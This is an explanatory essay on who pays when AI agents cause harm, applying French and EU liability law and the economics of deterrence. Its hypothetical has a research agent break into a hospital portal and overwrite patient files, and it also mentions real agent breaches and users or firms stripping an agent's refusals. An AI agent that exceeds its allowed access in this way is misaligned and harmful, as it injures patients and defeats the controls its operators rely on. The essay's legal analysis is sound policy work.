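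There are no reports of OpenAI paying a fine or compensation. It isn't clear that the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, he didn't answer directly.

His government now plans an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that didn't take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by a model they developed. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

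France has a similar gap. Breaking into a computer system is a crime there only if someone does it knowingly, and under article 121-2 a prosecutor has to identify that person before a court can convict the company. The Australian offence would punish the company without that step, so it is probably the closest any government's proposal has come to what Macron described.

### Two hypothetical French breaches

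Suppose the same unreleased agent had broken into a French health statistics portal and taken unpublished figures, without touching any patient's file, and the public body that runs the portal had spent €200,000 checking and repairing it. To recover that money from OpenAI, the public body would have to show that OpenAI had been careless. Testing an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards would be decent evidence, but it might not be enough. The EU's new rules on defective products wouldn't help, because they compensate only individuals.

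A more serious breach illustrates more of the law. Suppose that in 2027 an American developer sells a research agent in France, and a French consulting firm subscribes to it. An analyst there asks the agent to compare regional spending on diabetes. The agent breaks into a hospital's portal, copies thousands of patients' files and overwrites some of them.

One patient's file no longer mentions her penicillin allergy. A doctor gives her penicillin, and she spends a week in intensive care. A second patient's HIV status appears online, and a psychiatrist later diagnoses him with depression. A thief uses a third patient's leaked bank details to take €4,000 from her account.

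The American company is the developer, the consulting firm is the deployer and the analyst is the user, all unknown to the patients.

### What the developer would owe

The patient with the allergy has the best claim because of the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems that run on the developer's own servers. A manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries that a defective product causes.

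ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the manufacturer is the company that developed the agent or sells it under its own brand. Its terms of use cannot take away the victim's claim. Because this developer is American, the patient could also claim from whoever imported the agent into the EU or represents the developer there. She would then not have to collect the money in California.

As with the AI Act's fines, a chief executive isn't liable just because she runs such a company. For harm covered by the directive, the company pays and the victim can't use these rules against its chief executive, so Macron already has what he asked for.

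According to Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, a report for the Paris bar, the directive covers only physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't strictly professional, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It abolishes the minimum for property damage, which was €500 in France. The maker of an agent that wiped a family's photos could therefore have to pay compensation, but the hospital can't claim for its overwritten files because it uses them professionally.

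The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination, as the French member of parliament Sacha Houlié points out in a written question to the government, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*. The man with HIV can probably claim because a psychiatrist diagnosed his depression, but he couldn't if he had been humiliated and miserable without becoming ill.

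The woman who lost €4,000 can't claim either, but her bank would normally have to refund her, because EU payment rules make banks repay transactions their customers didn't authorise. She might have more trouble getting a refund if she had given an agent her own password. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who do this will bear the losses themselves.

The French public health insurer would pay most of the hospital bill for the patient with the allergy and could then claim that money back from whoever was liable, so she might not be the main claimant.

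### Proving that the agent was defective

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as safe as the law requires. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers when someone asks it for statistics is surely defective. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour, so a developer can't avoid liability by saying that its agent acted unexpectedly.

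The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, and most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over the relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the agent was defective.

The directive also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Its example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.

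Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. Hers may not be typical, because the agent's actions led to the penicillin only through an overwritten file and a doctor. But if the technology makes the proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

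All of this assumes she knows whose agent it was. She can't ask a court for a company's records without knowing which company to name, and a hospital that finds a damaged file may not know that an AI agent was involved.

### The developer's defences

A developer doesn't have to pay if it never placed the agent on the market or put it into service. This would protect OpenAI if a test in California, like the one that reached Medicare, injured a French patient. The directive covers companies that make software for their own use, but only once they first use it in the EU in the course of business. A French developer running the same test in Paris might therefore be more exposed to liability than an American one, although no court has yet decided whether a test counts as use.

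The developer can also argue that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence was designed for products like toasters, which the manufacturer no longer controls after selling them. Kowalski explains that manufacturers now remain responsible for software they still control, for example because they can update it. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can rarely use this defence.

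The company's most promising argument may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, since AI agents do surprise their developers. But the standard is what anyone could have known, including other companies. After the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches, it would be hard to argue that nobody knew agents could break into websites.

### Whether France has adopted the directive

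A directive needs a national law to put it into effect, and France has until 9 December 2026 to pass one. It may well be late. The justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris bar for comment in January, and on 20 October ActuIA still described the directive as due to be transposed by the deadline.

Kowalski found that the draft also didn't expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm or the loss of private data, and he wanted both added. France can't leave them out, because the directive requires the same level of protection in every member state.

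If France misses the deadline, the patient couldn't rely directly on the directive against a private company. She would have to use the older product liability rules in the Civil Code, which don't mention software, and ask the judges to interpret them as consistently with the directive as possible. She might also be able to sue the French state for the delay. An agent released before the deadline stays under the old rules, at least until its developer changes it substantially, which AI developers may do soon after release.

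### Data protection law

The man with HIV has another claim, most obviously against the hospital. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is its "controller". A controller that breaks the rules must compensate anyone who suffers as a result, for distress as well as for lost money.

The hospital would object that it was a victim too. Bulgaria's tax agency made a similar argument after hackers put millions of people's data online in 2019. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a break-in doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the agency has to prove its security was adequate. The court also held that fear of misuse can count as damage. So the patient can claim from the hospital without knowing anything about the AI agent.

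He could also argue that the developer became a controller when its agent copied his file onto its servers. That argument seems reasonable if the developer kept the file or trained a model on it, but less so if it deleted everything as soon as it noticed. If the hospital is public, he would generally have to sue it in an administrative court and the developer in a civil one, and the two courts might disagree about what happened.

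### The AI Liability Directive

Victims whose losses fall outside both sets of rules must prove that someone was at fault. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make that easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused what the AI did.

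The Commission announced in February 2025, the same week that Macron hosted an AI summit in Paris, that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*.

I don't think French victims lost as much as the proposal's name suggests. It would still have required them to prove fault, and French judges can already order a company to hand over evidence before a trial begins. Losing the presumption matters more, because a victim who can show that the developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have caught the problem.

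The withdrawal left these claims to national law. In France, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it. This rule covers lost money, distress and a company's own costs, so the hospital could use it to recover its repair bill.

Another French rule makes whoever has custody of a thing pay for the damage it does, even if they were not at fault. The rule works well for physical objects such as bicycles and gas cylinders, but whether it covers software is unsettled. If it does, lawyers would have to argue whether the developer or the consulting firm had custody of the agent.

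LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l’IA ?* says that, without special rules for AI, courts are working out case by case how designers and users share liability. For now, the main losses from the hypothetical breach look roughly like this:

| Loss | Product liability | Data protection law | Fault rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic reaction | Yes | Possibly | If someone was careless |
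| Diagnosed depression | Probably | Yes, if security was inadequate | If someone was careless |
| Distress without illness | No | Yes, if security was inadequate | If someone was careless |
| Stolen €4,000 | No | Yes, if security was inadequate | If someone was careless |
| Hospital's repair costs | No | No | If someone was careless |

### If the consulting firm or its analyst was at fault

Suppose the agent normally asks for a person's approval before it enters any site that requires a login, and the consulting firm turned this check off because the requests were annoying. The firm was careless, so the patients can claim from it under the fault rules. But the developer provided the switch and could easily have foreseen that customers would use it. If an agent without that check is unsafe, the developer probably remains liable to the injured patients, and the firm's part in the harm doesn't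 reduce what the developer must pay them.

Liability would be different if the firm had rebuilt the agent, for example by retraining the underlying model to ignore refusals. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. The firm would then be strictly liable, and the developer could argue that the agent it sold did not have the defect. Most real cases will fall between changing a setting and rebuilding the agent, and disputes over which one they resemble will be expensive.

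If the safeguard was on but the analyst told the agent to break into the portal, she has committed a crime, and the patients can sue her personally. They would rather sue her employer, which normally has to pay for harm its staff cause at work. The firm avoids liability only if she acted outside her duties, without permission and for her own purposes.

If she had just written a careless prompt, such as one telling the agent to get the figures "whatever it takes", the firm would pay instead of her. French law generally protects employees from victims' claims if they stay within the limits of their job, much as the separable-fault rule protects directors.

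The developer could be liable in either case. People can reasonably expect an agent to refuse a plain request to hack a hospital, though they can expect a little less of it if the analyst spent two days convincing it that she was the hospital's own security tester.

### If the chief executive had read a warning

Suppose the developer's safety team had told the chief executive that the agent broke into websites in one in fifty tests, and she approved its release anyway. The warning would change little for the patient with the allergy, because the patient doesn't have to prove fault. It would mainly defeat the developer's argument that nobody could have known about the problem.

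It is much more useful to the hospital and the woman who lost €4,000, because they do have to prove fault. In a related ruling in November 2023, France's highest civil court held that victims can bring a fault claim alongside a product liability claim if, for instance, the manufacturer kept selling a product it knew was defective. The cases concerned Mediator, a diabetes drug that damaged patients' hearts.

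The chief executive might now be personally liable too. She would owe the patients compensation only if a court found a separable fault. To charge her over the injury, a prosecutor would have to show that she had exposed people to a particularly grave risk she must have known about. A break-in in one of fifty tests is alarming, but the warning didn't mention allergies or hospitals, so I think a conviction would be possible but far from certain.

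If the safety team had written that the agent was altering medical records, her position would be much worse, but the patients would still get most or all of their money from the company.

### If the company hid the breach

Concealment creates a new fault but doesn't make the developer responsible for harm that has already happened. Suppose the agent overwrote the patient's file on 1 March, the developer found out on 5 March, and the doctor gave her penicillin on 20 March. A phone call to the hospital could have prevented the injury, so she has a good fault claim based on the developer's silence alone. She would have that claim even if the agent was still in testing and the product liability rules didn't apply.

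The GDPR requires a controller to report most breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. If the files taken in Australia had been French patients' records, and OpenAI had counted as their controller, its deadline would have passed by 15 August. It sent its email on 10 September. The hospital has the same duty, but it can't report a breach until it knows about it.

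The chief executive faces the greatest personal risk in this version. In France, a data controller that fails to report a breach as the GDPR requires commits a crime, punishable for an individual by up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. If she ordered her staff to keep quiet about stolen medical records, a court could also quite easily find a separable fault, because she acted deliberately and hiding a danger from patients is not part of running a company.

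Even then, much depends on whether the developer was a controller, which is a question about the company's role, not the chief executive's.

### How the companies would divide the bill

It is usually easier to decide who is responsible inside the developer than which company caused the harm. The hypothetical breach involves only one developer, but many companies sell agents built on another company's model. The seller then counts as the manufacturer, and the model's developer as the maker of a component. Under the directive, the patient can claim from either or both. Kowalski complained that the French draft didn't make this clear, and warned that a victim with no clear claim against the model's developer could go unpaid if the seller was bankrupt.

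A court may have to decide whether the agent broke in because of the model, the seller's instructions to it, the firm's settings or the analyst's request. An agent can act differently when given the same task twice, so running it again may not show the cause. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial.

If the developer and the consulting firm are both liable for the patient's injury, she can collect the full amount from either without waiting for them to settle how to share the cost. Suppose a court awards her €300,000 and the consulting firm pays. It sues the developer to get most of that back, but their contract limits the developer's liability to one year of the firm's subscription fees for the agent, which were €20,000. The directive stops the developer from using such a clause against the patient, but generally not against another business. If the clause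 holds, the consulting firm recovers only €20,000 and bears the remaining €280,000.

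## Which kind of liability makes companies more careful

A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Pursuing chief executives as well is mainly useful when that reason is too weak. This can happen because the company may be unable to pay for all the harm it could cause, or because the person running it may stand to lose far less than the company does.

### Harm the company can't pay for

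Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed why such a company takes too few precautions. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because a court can't take more than that.

Suppose an accident has probability p and would do harm H, and a court could collect at most A from the company. On average, society loses p × H, but the company loses only p times the smaller of H and A.

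Suppose an AI agent could do €100 billion of damage, perhaps by shutting down payment systems across Europe. Its developer is strictly liable but can pay at most €20 billion. For €500 million, the developer could build a monitoring system that cuts the chance of this disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society's expected loss would fall from €2 billion to €1 billion, so the system is worth twice its cost. But the developer doesn't build it, because its expected payments would fall only from €400 million to €200 million, which saves less than the system costs.

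A developer with €150 billion would have to pay for the whole disaster. Building the system would save it the full €1 billion, so the developer builds it.

Shavell found that judgment-proof companies are more careful under a fault rule, which makes them liable only when they were careless, because proper care then lets them escape liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. If the courts treat the monitoring system as proper care, a developer that builds it expects to pay no damages.

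| Developer's payable assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under a fault rule | Does it spend the €500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €200 million | €400 million | No |
| €30 billion | €300 million | €600 million | Only under a fault rule |
| €150 billion | €1 billion | €2 billion | Yes |

This is an advantage of fault rules, but victims get nothing if the developer built the system and the disaster happened anyway. Fault rules also work only if a court can tell afterwards what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult with technology this new.

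A judgment-proof company may also take on projects that no company should. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

### A trillion-dollar company and a start-up

OpenAI or Anthropic could have trouble paying €100 billion, even though investors value each at more than $1 trillion. That value is mostly what investors will pay today for profits they expect in later years, while a court can collect a company's cash, investments and equipment. The company could borrow more or sell new shares, but it would have to do so just after its agent had brought down Europe's payment systems, when lenders would be nervous and customers might be leaving.

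A company's market value still affects how careful it is. When a trillion-dollar company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose the trillion, even if the victims collect only a small part of it. The owners therefore have good reason to avoid any accident big enough to ruin the company, but no reason to care how much bigger it gets. In the American magazine Noema, Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At €3 million a life, the harm would be €3 trillion, and a company that would already be bankrupt at €1 trillion has no financial reason to prevent the rest.

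Liability does less to make a small developer careful, because the company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a ten-person company with €2 million sells an agent that handles payments and could lose its customers €50 million. A €100,000 safeguard would cut the chance of that loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would save society €500,000 on average but the company only €20,000, so the company would lose money by buying it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies selling AI legal advice, which are often young and short of money. Their contracts also often limit what customers can claim.

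*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI, cites strong evidence that companies behave this way, though the evidence comes from studies of environmental liability. The paper argues that large companies can be judgment-proof too.

One answer is to make the bigger company behind a start-up pay, since many small developers build their agents on another company's AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) tests this mathematically. Liability gives the AI model's provider more reason to make sure its customers invest in safety, but it also cuts everyone's profits, leaving less money to invest. It helps overall if safety spending can prevent most of the cost of accidents, but can backfire otherwise. In one version of the analysis, the only effect is that the provider charges higher fees. These results come from equations rather than real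 companies, but they are a good reason not to assume that more liability always means more safety.

### A chief executive with less to lose

Even the developer with €150 billion might not build the monitoring system, because the chief executive makes that decision and could lose money by building it. Suppose building it would delay a launch and cost her a €10 million bonus, while the disaster would cost her €200 million in shares and future pay. Cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth €2 million to her, so she is €8 million better off skipping the system, even though it would save her company €500 million on average after its cost.

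A founder with €20 billion of shares would decide differently, because if the disaster halved their value, the monitoring system would be worth €100 million to him. Company liability therefore works fairly well on founders who still own a lot of the company, and badly on chief executives who own little or none of it. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

The company could try to write a contract that makes an employee lose more after an accident, but Polinsky and Shavell (1993) explain in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* why that often isn't enough. In their example, an employee earning about $32,000 can reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4 percent to 1 percent by making an effort whose burden he values at $2,000. That effort would prevent $15,000 of expected harm. But his employer can at most withhold his wages, and reducing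 the chance of losing $32,000 by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to him, so he doesn't make the effort.

If the state can also fine him $100,000, the same effort is worth $4,000 to him, so he makes it. The state can collect more than his employer can because people who don't pay a fine may go to jail, which gives them a strong reason to find the money. If even the fine is too little, the state can threaten prison directly.

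The employer gains too. It has to pay higher wages to someone who risks a fine, but it pays for fewer accidents, and its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 or less. If Polinsky and Shavell are right, shareholders in AI companies should want the law to hold chief executives personally liable.

One proposal would keep strict liability for the company and punish individuals only for carelessness. French law is already very similar for injuries caused by defective AI agents, but a victim can sue a chief executive only for something worse than ordinary carelessness.

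They also argue that making a company pay more than the harm it caused usually does no good, because a company that pays for all the harm is already doing what it can to control its staff. The exception is when the company might escape liability. If only one victim in four can trace a loss to an AI agent, the company should pay four times the harm when it is caught.

Their argument doesn't fully fit AI companies. In 1993 they thought even top executives were unlikely to have several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. Some AI executives have far more, so their companies could threaten them with bigger losses. The model also assumes that the company faces the full cost of the harm and wants its staff to be careful. A judgment-proof company, which can't pay all the damages it owes, may be content with a chief executive who cuts corners.

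### Punishing the shortcut or the disaster

Even a harsh penalty is a weak deterrent for anybody if it applies only after a rare disaster. The chief executive gains €8 million on average by skipping the monitoring system. If the law fined her only after a disaster, which has a 2 percent chance of happening, the fine would have to exceed €400 million to change her mind. If one in ten chief executives in her position received five years in prison after such a disaster, she would serve less than four days on average for skipping the system. Many people fear prison more than that average suggests, but others are sure that the disaster won't happen to them.

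If instead a regulator inspected AI companies and caught half of those that had skipped the system, a fine of just over €16 million would be enough. This favours rules that punish skipping a precaution, as banking regulators and the EU's AI Act can, over rules that apply only after someone is hurt. The same reasoning applies to fines on companies as well as on people. But a regulator has to know which precautions matter, and a developer may know that much better.

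### New England bankers, British managers and Sarbanes-Oxley

The best evidence that personal liability changes behaviour comes from New England banks between 1867 and 1880, which Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the law changed had less to lose than one who had married before it.

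Banks whose managers married after the law changed borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest where the law had protected the most property, which makes it harder to explain the differences simply by the later-married bankers being younger or more reckless.

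This is good evidence that people who run companies take fewer risks when their own property is at stake, but it only partly applies to AI. Those bankers could lose their homes over bad loans, a risk they understood well. A chief executive who doesn't know how her company's AI agent might fail can't avoid the failure as easily, although she can pay for more tests.

Britain's rules for senior bank managers are much closer to what people propose for AI, but the evidence about them is weaker. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, surveyed 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Of the senior managers who replied, 94 percent said the rules had improved behaviour in the industry.

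Those managers were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, and the PRA itself urged caution about the result. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was also under a tenth of the firms covered. A separate survey of bank staff is more convincing. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. But the survey had no comparison group of banks without the rules, and the mix of staff surveyed changed over those years.

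In interviews for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), some senior people in the industry described more conscientious decisions and better records of them under the rules. Others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. The general view was that the rules had done little to put people off senior jobs, which weakens the objection that careful people would refuse to run an AI company if they were personally liable.

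British regulators have punished few people under the rules, so the threat of a fine may not explain why behaviour changed. The PRA mostly uses the rules in its routine meetings with banks, where it asks which manager is responsible for fixing a problem. Around 70 percent of its supervisors said the rules had helped them hold people to account. A government that copied the rules for AI without hiring similar supervisors might get little more than paperwork.

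In October 2026, British regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which could save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026)). Certification covers staff below the senior managers, so the proposal offers little evidence about whether naming a chief executive works. It does suggest that extending personal accountability far down a company is expensive.

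Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made American chief executives certify their companies' accounts, have better data and more confusing results. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking*, compared American companies with British and Canadian ones that weren't listed in the United States, using data from 1994 to 2006. After the Act, the American companies invested less and kept more cash relative to the others, and their share prices varied less. Bargeron and colleagues couldn't rule out that some other change in the United States caused these differences, but they knew of none that would explain them.

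Other researchers looked at Section 404, the part of the Act that requires companies to assess their financial controls. Small companies could delay complying, which made its effects easier to isolate. In *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment*, Albuquerque and Zhu found no fall in investment among small companies that had to comply. They argued that the earlier studies couldn't separate the Act's effects from those of other events at the time. Gao and Zhang (2018) found that companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents.

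None of these studies isolates the effect of threatening chief executives, because the Act also changed boards and audits. They measure investment and patents, which are poor indicators of care. An AI company that became more cautious might delay a dangerous agent, but it might also cut its safety research.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could solve the judgment-proof problem without making the chief executive liable. If the law required the developer with €20 billion to insure against the full €100 billion, a fair premium would be €2 billion without the monitoring system and €1 billion with it. The developer would therefore spend €500 million on the system to save €1 billion in premiums.

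The company wouldn't buy that insurance voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would cover harm it could never pay for anyway. The law would therefore have to require the insurance.

The scheme also depends on whether the insurer can tell how much care the developer takes. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium however careful the developer is, and a fully covered developer then has no financial reason to take care. In Shavell's analysis, that is worse than having no insurance. An insurer can easily check that a monitoring system exists, but it will struggle to check whether anyone acts on the alarms.

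*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that cyber insurance began with broad, expensive policies and developed into specialised ones that require particular security measures, and argues that AI insurance could develop the same way. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that cyber insurers and their customers sometimes preferred lawyers to safety engineers, and hid what they learned from incidents so that nobody could use it as evidence of negligence.

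A €100 billion policy may also be impossible to buy, given Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of the insurance industry. A government could require companies to buy as much cover as insurers will sell, which would help far more with the ten-person payments company than with the largest developers. It could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out some companies that should be allowed to operate.

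### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes extra damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse, to address harm that nobody can insure.

In the example, the developer with €20 billion would leave €80 billion of a disaster unpaid, which at a 2 percent chance is €1.6 billion on average. Suppose the same fault also has a 40 percent chance of causing a minor incident, and the monitoring system would halve that chance too. If a court added €4 billion to the damages for each minor incident, the developer's expected payments would be €2 billion without the system and €1 billion with it. Those are the same amounts as if it could pay for the whole disaster, so it would build the system.

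A judge would have to be very sure of those probabilities to award €4 billion for an incident that caused perhaps €1 million of harm. French courts generally compensate victims only for the harm they suffered, so France would also need a new law to allow such an award.

Weil accepts that his proposal can deter only disasters that tend to follow smaller, more likely incidents. He has also conceded, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might prevent the smaller incidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. If the developer could halve the minor incidents for €100 million by patching their visible symptoms, it would save €800 million in expected punitive damages and leave the larger risk unchanged. He proposes basing the punitive damages on how closely the two risks are correlated, which would make the judge's task even harder.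 A €4 billion penalty would also give the developer a strong reason not to disclose a breach, so the law would have to require companies to report incidents.

By February 2026, Weil was proposing to combine punitive damages, strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the notice of a talk at Harvard College (2026). That combination makes sense because insurance can address the harms that insurers understand, and punitive damages can address some of the others.

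### Taking back pay

Clawback means reclaiming a bonus after something goes wrong. It might seem the obvious compromise for Macron, because the company still pays first but the chief executive could lose a bonus.

Reclaiming a bonus is too weak on its own, because it makes a shortcut unprofitable only if the chief executive is nearly certain to be caught. If the company reclaims the €10 million bonus whenever a regulator discovers that the monitoring system is missing, and the regulator discovers half of such cases, she still keeps €5 million on average and comes out €3 million ahead.

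Banks use their power to cut pay. British firms reported cutting the variable pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the Prudential Regulation Authority couldn't confirm that its rules for senior managers had led to more of these cuts.

Companies can also work around rules on pay. When the EU capped bankers' bonuses, banks raised fixed salaries enough to keep their executives, according to Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*. The banks' risk-adjusted performance got worse. Although a clawback differs from a cap, an AI company could respond to a clawback rule in the same way, by paying more in salary that nobody can reclaim.

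### Who really pays the executive's damages

Personal liability can turn back into company liability if the company reimburses its chief executive or buys insurance for her.

Polinsky and Shavell would let a company reimburse an executive for her liability, as long as the two together pay for exactly the harm done. A company that bears the rest of the cost will reimburse her only when sparing her the risk is worth more than the resulting loss of care. But that reasoning fails when the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm. A developer with €20 billion ignores €80 billion of a €100 billion disaster when it decides whether to protect her, so it will protect her too generously.

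Shavell's point about insurers also applies to executives. An insurer that can't see whether an executive heeds warnings can't charge her more for ignoring them, so the insurance weakens her reason to be careful.

The New England bankers had no such insurance, which came into use only in the twentieth century. When their banks failed, they could lose their own property. A law that lets AI companies pay their executives' damages shouldn't be expected to have the same effect.
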